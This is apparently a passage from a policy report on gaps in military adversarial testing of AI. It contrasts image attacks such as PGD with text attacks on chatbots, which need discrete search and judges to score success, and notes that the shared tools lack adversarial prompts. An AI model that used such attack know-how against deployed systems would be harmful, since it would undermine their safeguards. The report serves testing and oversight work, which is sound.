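The tools from GARD are best at testing models that interpret images. The military's purchases have moved toward generative AI, which produces text, pictures or code, but military test policy does not yet fully cover it. The 2024 manual excludes generative AI and reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, until test procedures for them mature. The guidebook describes the testing of generative AI as "still in its infancy" and leaves a fuller treatment to a later edition.

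Attacking text is also a different technical problem from attacking images. PGD relies on tiny changes to pixel values, but words can't be changed by tiny amounts, so an attack on text has to search through separate choices. Scoring is harder too, because a question to a chatbot may have many acceptable answers and many harmful ones, while an image of a stop sign has one correct label. Testers therefore need rules or trained judges to decide whether an attack succeeded, and a different judge can change the score.

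MYSTIC DEPOT's request for adversarial prompts suggests that officials want to close this gap, but JATIC's shared interface still supported only image tasks in December 2025. An office buying a chatbot in 2026 therefore could not get a suitable attack from JATIC's standard set, and the manual's requirement for adversarial live-fire testing would not apply to the purchase.
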